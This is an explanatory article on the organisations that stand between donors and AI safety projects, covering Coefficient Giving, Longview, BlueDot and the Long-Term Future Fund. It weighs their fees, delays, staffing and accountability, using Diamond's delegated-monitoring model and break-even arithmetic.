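# Intermediaries between funders and grantees in AI safety: what they add in oversight and what they cost in money and time

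## What stands between a donor and an AI safety project, and how to count its cost

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Private donors pay for much of it, usually through at least one intermediary, an organization that receives, allocates or administers the money before it reaches the people doing the work. An intermediary may be a large organization with dozens of grantmakers, a fund with one full-time employee, or a charity that holds a project's money in return for a percentage. Each one adds cost and, its defenders argue, some judgement or oversight that the donor could not supply as cheaply.

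### Kinds of intermediary and the jobs they do

The kinds of intermediary differ mainly in who chooses the projects. Most of the examples below appear in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders published by Manifund, which is itself an intermediary.

| Kind | Example | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaking house | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Its own staff |
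| Donor adviser | Longview Philanthropy | The donor, on the staff's advice |
| Pooled fund | Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | The fund's managers, using several donors' money |
| Regranting programme | Manifund | Individuals called regrantors, each with a budget of other people's money |
| Shared evaluation platform | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Lightcone Commons | The funders, guided by evaluators who assess the applications |
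| Fiscal sponsor | Effective Ventures | The donor; the sponsor receives and administers the money |

These types of intermediary overlap. Longview advises wealthy donors and also runs funds, and Manifund lets any donor back a project directly or through a regrantor. Companies sometimes use an outside administrator too, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, did for its AI Safety Fund.

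Between them, these intermediaries do five jobs. The first is finding projects. Donors working alone hear from people who happen to know them, whereas Coefficient's staff find most of their grantees through their own research. The second is judging the projects, which in this field often means reading a technical proposal and guessing whether the result would matter if the project succeeded.

A grantee's legal form can stop a grant. US donors can generally deduct gifts to a tax-exempt charity with 501(c)(3) status, which a lone researcher or a month-old group doesn't have. A fiscal sponsor can receive the gift for them under its own status. Paying the grant involves a contract, a transfer that may cross borders, and due diligence on identity, legality, conflicts of interest and the use of funds. Afterward, someone has to read the grantee's reports, ask what happened to the work, and decide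 whether to renew the grant.

Few intermediaries do all five. A fiscal sponsor can provide a legal entity and handle payments without judging whether the research is good, and an adviser can find and judge projects without holding the money. This is one reason a single grant can involve several intermediaries.

### A chain with two layers

The following route is a real one:

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz → Coefficient Giving → BlueDot Impact → a person moving into AI safety work

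Tuna and Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook, are Coefficient's main funders. BlueDot is a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026. According to Manifund, Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million in 2025. In September 2026 Coefficient also handed BlueDot its programme of grants for people changing careers, with a further grant to support it. Applicants to that programme used to have one intermediary, Coefficient, between them and the donors, and now they have two. Coefficient assesses BlueDot as an organisation, and BlueDot assesses the applicants.

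By 1 November BlueDot had made 95 career transition grants, averaging about $59,000, and 1,181 smaller "rapid grants", averaging about $3,000. Nobody can tell which of those dollars originally came from Tuna and Moskovitz, because the $25.6 million is general support and BlueDot's chief executive puts its total fundraising at $71 million.

Chains like this complicate any count of the field's money, because the same dollar can appear once as Coefficient's grant and again as BlueDot's. Manifund acknowledges this double counting but thinks it makes little difference to the overall picture. That seems right for the field's total, but double counting can matter a good deal for a small organization's figures. In the first ten months of 2026, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent gaps, made $2.77 million in grants through its Manifund account, while Manifund's whole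 platform moved $7.05 million. If the platform's total includes those grants, nearly two fifths of it came from another intermediary.

### The sums involved in late 2026

The rows in Manifund's table add up to about $566 million of AI safety giving in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because more than half of it is a $1 billion allocation by Coefficient to catastrophic risks, a category wider than AI, and another $250 million is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Even so, the growth is large, and few people handle the money. The same rows add up to about 140 full-time staff, or roughly $13 million of expected 2026 giving per person.

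Much more may follow from people who own shares in AI companies. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, made the estimate that most commentators now repeat. Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, added three pools of wealth at the valuations of May 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company worth $850 billion comes to about $220 billion.
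- The founders of Anthropic, a rival AI developer, have pledged 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff took them to hold 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which gives about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees, with the company's matching gifts, add about $60 billion.

The total is $370 billion, and spending a tenth of it each year would add $37 billion in annual giving. If the valuations doubled and donors spent 15% a year, new giving would approach $100 billion a year.

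This is napkin arithmetic, as Ransohoff says, about what donors might intend to spend. Ransohoff warns that the companies could stumble and that donors could prove more cautious. The estimate also depends heavily on the payout rate. At 5%, the bottom of the essay's range for foundations, the yearly sum is $18.5 billion. AI safety would receive only part of this, because the money would also go to other causes, from global health to animal welfare. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has spoken of roughly $40 billion a year, but TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces that number to Ransohoff's model, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

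Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, but it is still uncertain how much of the resulting wealth will reach charitable projects, and when. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate of $156 billion for the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its match on those pledges. At the closing price on 23 November, they were worth about $144 billion. These figures exclude the founders' pledge, worth $112 billion at the offer price, which the company's filing describes as a revocable statement of intent. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days. Many employees will also give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. No rule requires these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

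New donors with little time and no grantmaking experience are the most likely to use intermediaries. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, said in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that, for fundraisers, ties to the advisers who plan donors' giving may matter more than ties to Anthropic employees. It is unclear how much of the new money will go through a few organizations. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two expected main channels, but Berger, Coefficient's CEO, has said publicly that he does not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant.

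### Why delegation can save money

The economic case for a middleman comes from the theory of banking. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, modelled a bank as a monitor that savers appoint, and Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, restated the model with numerical examples. Diamond's question was why savers lend through a bank when they could lend to firms directly and avoid the bank's costs.

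In the model only the borrower sees how the business is doing, and a borrower who reports low profits can keep the difference. Somebody therefore has to check. Let one proper check cost K. If n savers have each lent a part of the money and each of them checks, the bill is nK. If they appoint one monitor, they pay K once, but they cannot see whether the monitor did the work. Keeping the monitor honest costs a further amount, D. Delegation beats separate checking when

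K + D < nK.

Checking must also be worth doing at all, so K + D must be no larger than S, the loss that the check prevents. Discussions of grantmaking tend to leave out this second condition.

Suppose 20 donors each give $5,000 to a $100,000 project, and a proper check takes $1,000 worth of someone's time. If each donor checks the project separately, they spend $20,000 in total, a fifth of the grant. If one fund checks it for all of them, the fund spends $1,000, and the donors might spend another $3,000 on audits and reports to monitor the fund. The total is then $4,000, a saving of $16,000. With these numbers, using a fund saves money when there are at least five donors, since four separate checks would also cost $4,000.

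If the project needs only $3,000, about the size of BlueDot's average rapid grant, the $4,000 of checking costs more than the whole grant, so S cannot cover it. A sensible funder then pays for a much lighter check or none.

In Diamond's example, 10,000 savers have $100 each, one borrower needs $1 million, and a check costs $200. If each saver checked separately, the total cost would be $2 million, twice the loan. With no checks, expected losses are $200,000, because the savers can enforce repayment only by shutting down a borrower who pays too little, even one who has just had bad luck. A bank with a single loan does not help, since it fails whenever its borrower falls short, which happens 20% of the time. A bank with two independent loans fails only when both go wrong, which happens 4% of the time. Monitoring and delegation together then cost about $141,000 per loan, less than the $200,000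 in expected losses they avoid. As the number of independent loans grows, the delegation cost, D, falls towards zero.

That last result does not carry over easily to grants. Depositors can judge their bank by whether they get their money back, and a diversified bank that does its job will almost always repay them. A donor expects no repayment and may never find out if a fund's grants achieve little. Spreading the money over a hundred projects does not show whether the fund's managers chose well. Donors have to rely on reports, outside reviews and the threat to give elsewhere, so D stays well above zero.

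The model is also less informative about AI safety than it first appears, because n is often very small. With only one donor, there are no duplicate checks to save, so K + D is always larger than K. Two people supply most of Coefficient's money. For donors like them, a layer is worthwhile only if its staff can check more cheaply than the donor could, or choose better.

### Four kinds of cost

Fees are the easiest cost to see. The useful measure is the pass-through share, the fraction of a donor's dollar that reaches the project after all fees. When two layers each take a percentage, the second takes its cut from what the first has left:

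- The donor gives $100,000.
- A fund keeps 5%, which leaves $95,000.
- A fiscal sponsor keeps 7% of that, which leaves $88,350.

The pass-through share is 88.35%, slightly higher than the 88% you would get by adding the two rates and subtracting from 100%. Lightcone Commons quotes its fee as a percentage charged on top of the grant. With a 5% fee of this kind, a $100,000 grant costs the donor $105,000, so the fee is 4.8% of the total outlay. The difference is trivial on a single grant, but a donor comparing two bodies should convert both fees to the same base.

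Intermediaries sometimes spare a donor the second fee. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and sent part of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, Lightcone waived its charges on that contribution. An intermediary that advertises no fee still has salaries, which some other donor pays, and a fair count of the field's costs would include them.

The second cost is time. Each layer may have its own form, committee and queue. The time a grant takes through intermediaries should be compared with the time the donor would have taken alone, because direct funders can be slow too. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, closed two calls for AI safety proposals in May 2026 and promised decisions by the summer. According to Manifund, it had announced no awards by 1 November.

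Applicants do unpaid work that doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. At grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed under Manifund, 581 applicants competed in mid-2026 for $1 million, and 33 received grants. If each application took five hours and a researcher's time is worth $50 an hour, applicants did about $145,000 worth of unpaid work. With a 45-minute form, the length BlueDot states for its career grants, the total would have been about $22,000. Both sums rest on assumed hours and an assumed wage, but they suggest that the length of the form can matter more than an intermediary's fee. An intermediary can also reduce this work. Lightcone Commons imports applications already written for grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so applicants don't have to fill out a second form.

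Finally, the donor gives up control of the money. People who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund chose its managers and its way of working. When it closed, roughly $2.8 million of their money went to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through a platform with different evaluators, and about $0.9 million went to start a successor fund under a new head. None of the donors had chosen this change when they gave, though some may have welcomed it.

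### A break-even test

A rough formula puts fees, delay and quality on one scale. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs. A layer pays if

(1 − f)(1 + g)e^(−rT) > 1.

Here f is the fee as a share of the donor's outlay. The gain g is the extra value each granted dollar has because the intermediary chooses or oversees grants better than the donor would. The rate r is the value a grant loses with each month of delay, and T is the number of months the intermediary adds. The 1 on the right stands for a dollar the donor gives directly.

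Take a fee of 5%, a loss of 3% a month and two added months. The layer then pays only if g exceeds about 12%. Other cases, all at 3% a month, look like this:

| Fee | Months added | Gain in grant value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5% |
| 5% | 2 | 12% |
| 5% | 6 | 26% |
| 5%, then 7% | 2 | 20% |
| 5% | −10 | −22% |

The last row describes a donor who would have needed a year to find and pay a project alone but uses a fund that takes two months. T is negative because the fund is faster. This donor does better by using the fund even if its choices are a fifth worse than their own would have been. This may be the most realistic row in the table for an Anthropic employee whose shares would otherwise sit in a donor-advised fund.

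Most of the argument depends on the value of r. A loss of 3% a month compounds to about 30% over a year. That rate might be too low for work tied to a bill now before a legislature, and it is surely too high for an organisation with a year's reserves. For a researcher who will take another job if no answer comes within six weeks, the loss is close to zero until week six and nearly total afterwards, which no smooth curve describes well. The gain g is even harder to estimate, since a donor rarely learns what their own choice would have achieved. A fund's managers can still use the test to work out how much better than their donors they have to be. A 5% fee on its own requires an improvement of about 5%, whereas a six-month delay at 3% a month requires about 20%.

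The formula also leaves out the hours applicants spend, which count against a layer with long forms, and the donor's time, which almost any layer saves.

### Three meanings of accountability

Defenders often say that intermediaries add accountability, a word that covers three different relations. An intermediary can be strong in one and weak in another.

The most familiar kind of accountability is that of the grantee to the funder. A grantee reports on what it did with the money, and a funder who dislikes the report can decline to renew the grant. When money passes through several organizations, each recipient answers only to its direct funder. For example, a person with a BlueDot grant answers to BlueDot, and BlueDot answers to Coefficient.

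Diamond's D is the cost of keeping the intermediary accountable to the donor. A donor needs to know which grants the intermediary made and why, how they turned out, and whether any of the money went to the managers' friends. A donor who gives tens of millions can call and ask, but someone who gives $500 to a pooled fund depends on what the fund publishes.

Accountability to applicants and the public is the weakest of the three kinds of accountability in this field. Applicants want an answer, a date they can rely on and perhaps a reason. The public also has a claim, because tax relief on gifts costs the treasury money and the grants shape how a consequential technology develops. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across its causes, does not respond to most proposals. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it would soon share details of more than $130 million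 in AI resilience grants, but Manifund reports that it had published no list by 1 November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been more open about its failures. In September the head of the company that runs its rounds conceded that the 2026 process had caused confusion and delayed decisions.

The Tactical Opportunities Fund shows how much these relations can differ. Manifund expects it to give about $40 million in 2026 with roughly one full-time member of staff. Its donors may well receive full private accounts, but the fund publishes no yearly or itemised figures of its own. Manifund estimates that the fund has given $47 million since it began, and Manifund's public database of grants itemises only 9% of that.

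## Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy: large professional grantmaking staffs

Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy employ full-time staff who investigate projects and recommend large grants for a small number of very rich donors. This is close to what such a donor would get by hiring a private team, so it is a useful baseline for comparing the more elaborate arrangements in later sections.

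### From one couple's staff to funds for several donors

According to GiveWell, Coefficient began as a project inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and later became independent as Open Philanthropy. Tuna and Moskovitz fund it mainly through Good Ventures, a foundation they started in 2011. Open Philanthropy changed its name on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* that the aim was to help more funders find and support good opportunities.

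The main change for donors was that Coefficient turned its programmes into funds that several philanthropists could join. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it would also advise large donors for free, and Manifund puts the threshold for this advice at $250,000 a year. Coefficient said that other donors gave more than $100 million on its advice in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. The 2025 amount was perhaps a fifth of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient directed that year across all causes. Most of the outside money went to global health, so outside donors' share of Coefficient's AI safety funding was probably much smaller.

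Grantees saw less difference. The same staff still made the decisions, though applicants could now let Coefficient share their proposals with other philanthropists. Coefficient seems to have expected only modest results from this. In its call for AI governance proposals, as copied on the listings site Granted AI, it wrote that each of these donors gave far less than it did and was usually interested in only a narrow subset of its recommendations.

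The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018, and it has always served several donors. It looks for advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year and opens its private funds to donors giving more than $100,000. Its Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months.

### Grant sizes and staff numbers

The figures below come from Manifund's edition of 1 November 2026, and many are its compiler's best guesses. The averages are simple divisions.

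| | Coefficient Giving | Longview |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety giving in 2025 | $409 million | $60 million |
| Number of grants in 2025 | 232 | Not published |
| Average grant | $1.8 million | Unknown |
| AI safety staff, late 2026 | 75 | 18 |
| 2025 giving per staff member | $5.5 million | $3.3 million |
| Expected giving in 2026 | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Expected 2026 giving per staff member | $13 million | $11 million |

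Dividing 2025 money by 2026 staff probably understates what each person handled, since both organizations have been growing. Coefficient's staff count of 75 also includes a share of its operations, partnerships and communications staff. Only 43 people work on grants in its AI teams, which comes to about five grants and $9.5 million each. Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring materials that it has since taken down.

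Coefficient's $1 billion is hard to check. Manifund's figure covers more than AI, but Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, described a similar sum as AI grantmaking from Good Ventures alone. By autumn 2026, Coefficient's public lists showed 88 grants for the year, worth $287 million. Adding three large grants missing from those lists, including $160 million to Resolution, brings the visible total to about $527 million.

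The average grant also rose, from $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million for the 88 grants on the 2026 lists. Astralis Foundation, a younger funder with 12 staff, gave more than $30 million to just over 15 grantees in its first 18 months, or roughly $2 million each.

This model is inefficient for small grants because much of the work doesn't shrink with the grant. If each of Coefficient's 75 staff costs $200,000 a year, the total is $15 million, or about $65,000 for each of the 232 grants. That is less than 4% of an average grant but more than the full amount of a $50,000 grant. A grantmaker can spend less time investigating a small project, but somebody still has to write the contract, check the recipient's legal status and send the money.

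Time spent on small grants is also time that a grantmaker could spend on larger ones. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new recruit would direct more than $30 million in the first year, or about $130,000 per working day. Spending a day on a $50,000 grant therefore looks like a poor use of time, even if the grant is excellent.

Coefficient's recent choices are consistent with this calculation. It handed over its career grants to BlueDot, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organizations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

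### From first contact to payment

Some of Coefficient Giving's grants begin with an application. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance set a deadline of 25 January 2026 for expressions of interest.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. In the first, Strong Interest, an investigator identifies a possible grantee, arranges a conversation and, if still interested, sends senior staff a short write-up. If senior staff agree, the investigator does in-depth research and has more conversations. Some of Coefficient's funds regularly skip the first stage.

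The investigator often changes the project. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team, lists the usual requests in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026): a different budget, a longer or shorter grant, an extra hire, or a second payment that depends on milestones. He describes the investigator as an advocate too, because the senior people who approve a grant rarely have time to learn the subject themselves.

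Approval doesn't guarantee payment, because an award is not final until due diligence is complete, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The grant itself usually comes from another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, on Coefficient's recommendation. Even in this baseline case, a second institution often stands between the donor and the project.

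Coefficient promises decisions within three months on two of its open calls, one for capacity-building work and one for programmes and events on global catastrophic risk. Payment may take longer. There are few reports from applicants, and most come from people Coefficient turned down. One advocacy group, discussed below, supplied information for several months before Coefficient rejected its application. BlueDot, by comparison, reports taking 12 days on average to decide on a career transition grant.

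Longview has no open calls at present. A project that its staff haven't found can't join a queue.

### Is grantmakers' time the limit?

Muehlhauser argued in May 2026 that AI safety has more money than people able to direct it. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year. He divided the work into responding to proposals, renewing and expanding past grants, and creating new organizations. The third involves identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping that person start. It takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two, and Coefficient closed its AI governance call partly to free staff for it.

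Hazell made a similar case in March. He estimated that 30 to 60 people investigate and recommend AI safety grants, but he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. While at Coefficient, he regularly saw plausible proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them.

Both had something to gain from this view. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and had just extended the deadline for lack of applications. Hazell was about to join Astralis, another grantmaker that needs staff. But Hazell's account of good proposals going to waste does not flatter his former employer, so I give it more weight than the job advertisement. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) provides some outside support. It also found areas where nobody was paying attention and very good opportunities went unfunded, alongside others where funders would pick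 up all the obvious ones.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not persuaded, and in the comments on Muehlhauser's post he named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed out that the fund hires temporary evaluators who allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it is good enough, and that the fund should stop using it otherwise.

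Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money:

- It wants funders other than Coefficient, whose money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar.
- It developed room to grow soon after its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or expansion.

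Only the last two are shortages of staff time. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient wouldn't help a group that wants independence from Coefficient, and it wouldn't change the bar, which is a choice about standards.

Another commenter compared about 1,400 people working in AI safety with about 50 grantmakers. That is 28 people per grantmaker, or roughly three organizations of ordinary size, which seems a light load. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the field is probably larger than 1,400 and that the relevant comparison is with people who could work in it if they had funding. The commenter's ratio and Coefficient's own rate of about five public grants a year per grantmaker both suggest that reading applications can't take up most of a grantmaker's time. The case for more staff depends on the slower work of finding founders and shaping projects.

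The value of that slower work is uncertain. Hazell's main public example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and now trains cohorts of around 100. But MATS already had people running it when the grant arrived, so it is better evidence for small, speculative grants than for recruiting founders. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot judge them.

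Hiring still looks worthwhile on a rough calculation. At the previous section's illustrative loss of 3% a month, $30 million that waits a year loses about $9 million of its value. Even if Muehlhauser has overstated tenfold the effect of one hire, the loss is $900,000, well above a typical salary. This assumes that the new person finds projects as good as the existing ones and would not otherwise have done more useful work.

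Caleb Parikh, who ran the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed in August 2026, doubts that evaluator hours are the largest bottleneck in spending billions well. He puts more weight on the field's ability to notice and act on important considerations that others underrate. He thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop this ability, and that people who spend most of their week doing research or running organizations may have better judgment. Parikh has a stake in this view, as an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which relies on part-timers. He concedes that a fund making many small grants benefits from dedicated staff.

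Muehlhauser wants many of his recruits to work on strategy, so he and Parikh disagree less than it first appears. They differ on whether a grantmaking office is a good place for that work. Nobody has published a comparison of grants made by full-time staff and by part-time experts that could settle the question.

### Who the grantmakers are

A separate complaint, made by Jason Green-Lowe, concerns the grantmakers' backgrounds. Green-Lowe was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety legislation. In 2025 his post *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* warned that the group would close within 30 days without new money, because its usual donors had declined to fund it. The rest of the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many of the field's funders and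 grantees read. CAIP had shut down by the time the series ended. Green-Lowe was therefore criticizing people who had refused him money, and his remedy would have favoured groups like his own.

His evidence was a count of staff at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, which he compiled from LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. He found one person with clear experience in political advocacy, five close calls and ten with a little experience. He counted each close call as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one:

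1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5.

A similar count of people from research backgrounds came to 19, or almost four researchers for each advocate. He chose the weights himself, and the close calls included jobs that Longview had not yet filled. Clear researchers outnumber advocates 15 to 6 if all five close calls count as full advocates, and 15 to 1 if none do.

Green-Lowe concluded that grantmakers favour research because it is familiar to them, but his numbers can't establish that. He estimated that the wider field of US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, so funders who recruited from that field would end up with a similar mix of staff whether or not that mix biased their grantmaking.

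Green-Lowe also found nobody on the AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against published criteria and applicants could see the results. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, and estimated this would cost about half a percent of the money they give.

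He published his rejection letters to show what happens without such a system. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking in its letter but expressed doubts about its political aptitude and lobbying record, and gave no scores or benchmarks. Longview said only that there were more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Longview says it gives donors quantitative predictions with the grants it recommends, but rejected applicants do not receive that kind of account.

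Green-Lowe sent drafts to the five funders before publication. Several people corrected facts, but he thought none answered the main criticism. One grantmaker objected that advocates who knew they would be scored on meetings with congressional staff might hold hundreds of useless ones. Another warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate reliably that funders mostly had to make qualitative guesses. A critic on the Forum suggested that other groups did the work better for the cost. Green-Lowe replied that donors had told him much the same but wouldn't say which effects were cheaper elsewhere or how they measured them.

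Green-Lowe's account of the field weakens his case for scoring. He accepts that AI governance offers almost no feedback like a homelessness charity's count of the people it houses, so a score would have to rely on meetings, press mentions or edits to bills, whose connection to safety is uncertain. His case for written reasons is better, because after months of investigation a funder ought to be able to tell an organization which of the funder's published criteria it failed to meet, and doing so would take little extra time.

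Funders have moved somewhat in his direction on staffing. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June, and in summer 2026 Coefficient was recruiting for policy jobs in Washington.

### One donor's preferences, and whether more donors would loosen them

Tuna and Moskovitz can influence grants without reviewing each one, because grantmakers learn what their funders will support and founders learn what the grantmakers will recommend. Hazell writes that funders sometimes have firm preferences against work a grantmaker would like to support. This rarely troubled him at Coefficient, though he knew others who found it a much bigger problem.

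CAIP, for example, was a 501(c)(4) organization, a type of US nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors can't deduct their gifts. In the letter to CAIP, Open Philanthropy said it held such groups to an especially high bar because political sensitivities and the tax treatment made donors' money for them scarce. Even a grantmaker who admired CAIP would have faced that bar.

In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its AI policy funding free of any financial interest in companies that the policy would affect, but it doesn't limit the influence of the donors' opinions on Coefficient's decisions.

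Additional donors could reduce the influence of those opinions if they had different priorities and enough money to sustain a project that Good Ventures would not fund. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient now advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. But if they gave $100 million through it alongside $1 billion from Good Ventures, they would supply only 9% of the total. The same staff would also investigate projects for all the donors, so a mistake by the staff would affect every donor's money.

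Astralis depends less on one person. It pools money from well over a dozen donors, says that none of them dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, a tenth of Coefficient's expected giving.

In 2026 Moskovitz also began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, where evaluators outside Coefficient assess the applications. A project that Coefficient's staff reject can now seek his funding there.

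## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026: a pooled fund for small grants

Coefficient spends more than $50,000 on staff per grant, so people who need that much or less have had to look elsewhere. Many applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations and had people with other jobs choose the grants. Between its start in 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. These averaged about $42,000, compared with $1.8 million for Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2025.

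### How the fund worked

Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) ran the fund alongside three others, for global development, animal welfare and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. EA Funds was a project hosted by a larger charity, which was Effective Ventures until 2025 and then the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Legally, donors to the fund were giving to the host, which had to keep their money for that fund's grants. The fund's managers recommended grants, and the host checked that each one was lawful before paying it.

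The fund could support anything that might improve the long-term future, but in its last years most of the money went to reducing risks from AI. Individuals, companies and charities could apply. Many applicants were researchers who had just finished a training programme and wanted a few months' salary to continue a project. In late 2024 Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, wrote that more than two thirds of each cohort at the training programme MATS usually applied to the fund.

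Most managers worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund. In 2020 they ran three rounds a year with fixed deadlines. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with rolling applications, so that anyone could apply at any time. She believes this brought in good projects that other funders never saw. It also brought in far more work:

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
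| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Amount granted | $1.3 million | $9.1 million |

The fund paid 327 grants in the 16 months from January 2022 to April 2023, according to the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. That is about two fifths of all the grants it ever made.

In a public question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. He thought a comparable team at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, made 350 to 450 grants with seven or eight people. That is roughly 170 grants per person at the fund and 50 at Open Philanthropy, though the comparison is only rough because Habryka revised his Open Philanthropy figures after Zhang challenged them. At the previous section's assumed cost of $200,000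 per staff member, the fund spent about $1,200 on staff time per grant, or 3% of the average grant. This excludes the host's legal and payment work.

Donors' gifts didn't have to cover these costs. Open Philanthropy granted $602,000 for EA Funds' operating expenses in 2025, which was at most about 6% of EA Funds' turnover of at least $10 million. Other donors also paid some of the running costs. Nearly all of a small donor's gift could therefore reach grantees, but only because the field's largest funder was paying for the staff.

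That made the fund less independent than it looked. Bergal also worked at Open Philanthropy while she was chair. But she estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. If she was right, the fund was reaching people whom the larger funder would mostly have missed, which is the best evidence that the fund added something as an intermediary.

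### How long applicants waited

The available figures measure the time from application to decision, not to payment.

| Applications covered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | 29 days | Not given |
| Long-Term Future Fund, all years up to 2023 | Not given | 54 days |
| All EA Funds, applications from the previous 30 days, early 2024 | 15 days | 14 days |
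| All EA Funds, previous 60 days | 20 days | 23 days |
| All EA Funds, previous 90 days | 20 days | 25 days |

The mean wait was 54 days and the median was 29, which suggests that a few applicants waited very long. If nine in ten applicants waited 30 days on average, the other tenth must have averaged 270 days for the overall mean to reach 54. If the slow group was a fifth of all applicants, its average would be 150 days. These calculations are only illustrative, because the mean and median cover different periods and Bergal called the mean very unstable. But she also said the fund had taken a very long time over a small number of applications, which is consistent with a few very long waits.

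Even the median may understate how long serious applicants waited. Bergal and colleagues reported acceptance rates of 37.4% with desk rejections included and 50% without them, which implies that managers rejected about a quarter of applications at first reading. If the median includes those rejections, and all of them came within 29 days, only about a third of the remaining applicants had an answer by then.

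EA Funds had told applicants to expect a reply within eight weeks (56 days), and typically within four. The average wait was about as long as the stated maximum. In Zhang's question session, Ryan Carey, a Forum user, called the malfunction severe. He said applicants whose deadlines had passed might have to send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was happening. Zhang accepted much of this. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, agreed that the fund should set more accurate expectations but objected to the comparison with other funders. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

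Another participant, who had raised money from traditional foundations, guessed that most of them take three to six months and that four fifths of institutional funders take longer than two months. The guess is plausible, and the fund's average speed probably compared well. But a charity with other income can plan around a foundation that takes six months and says so, while someone deciding whether to turn down a job has a harder time with a fund that says four weeks and occasionally takes several months.

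Parikh gave the figures for early 2024 in the comments on *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2024). They look much better, but a critic in the thread pointed out that they cover only applications from the past 90 days. None of those can have waited more than 90 days, so the figures leave out the long delays that people were complaining about. The critic asked for the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles for applications at least three months old, along with the share still waiting for an answer. Parikh promised only to make a note to put some statistics on the website, because keeping them up to date takes a lot of work.

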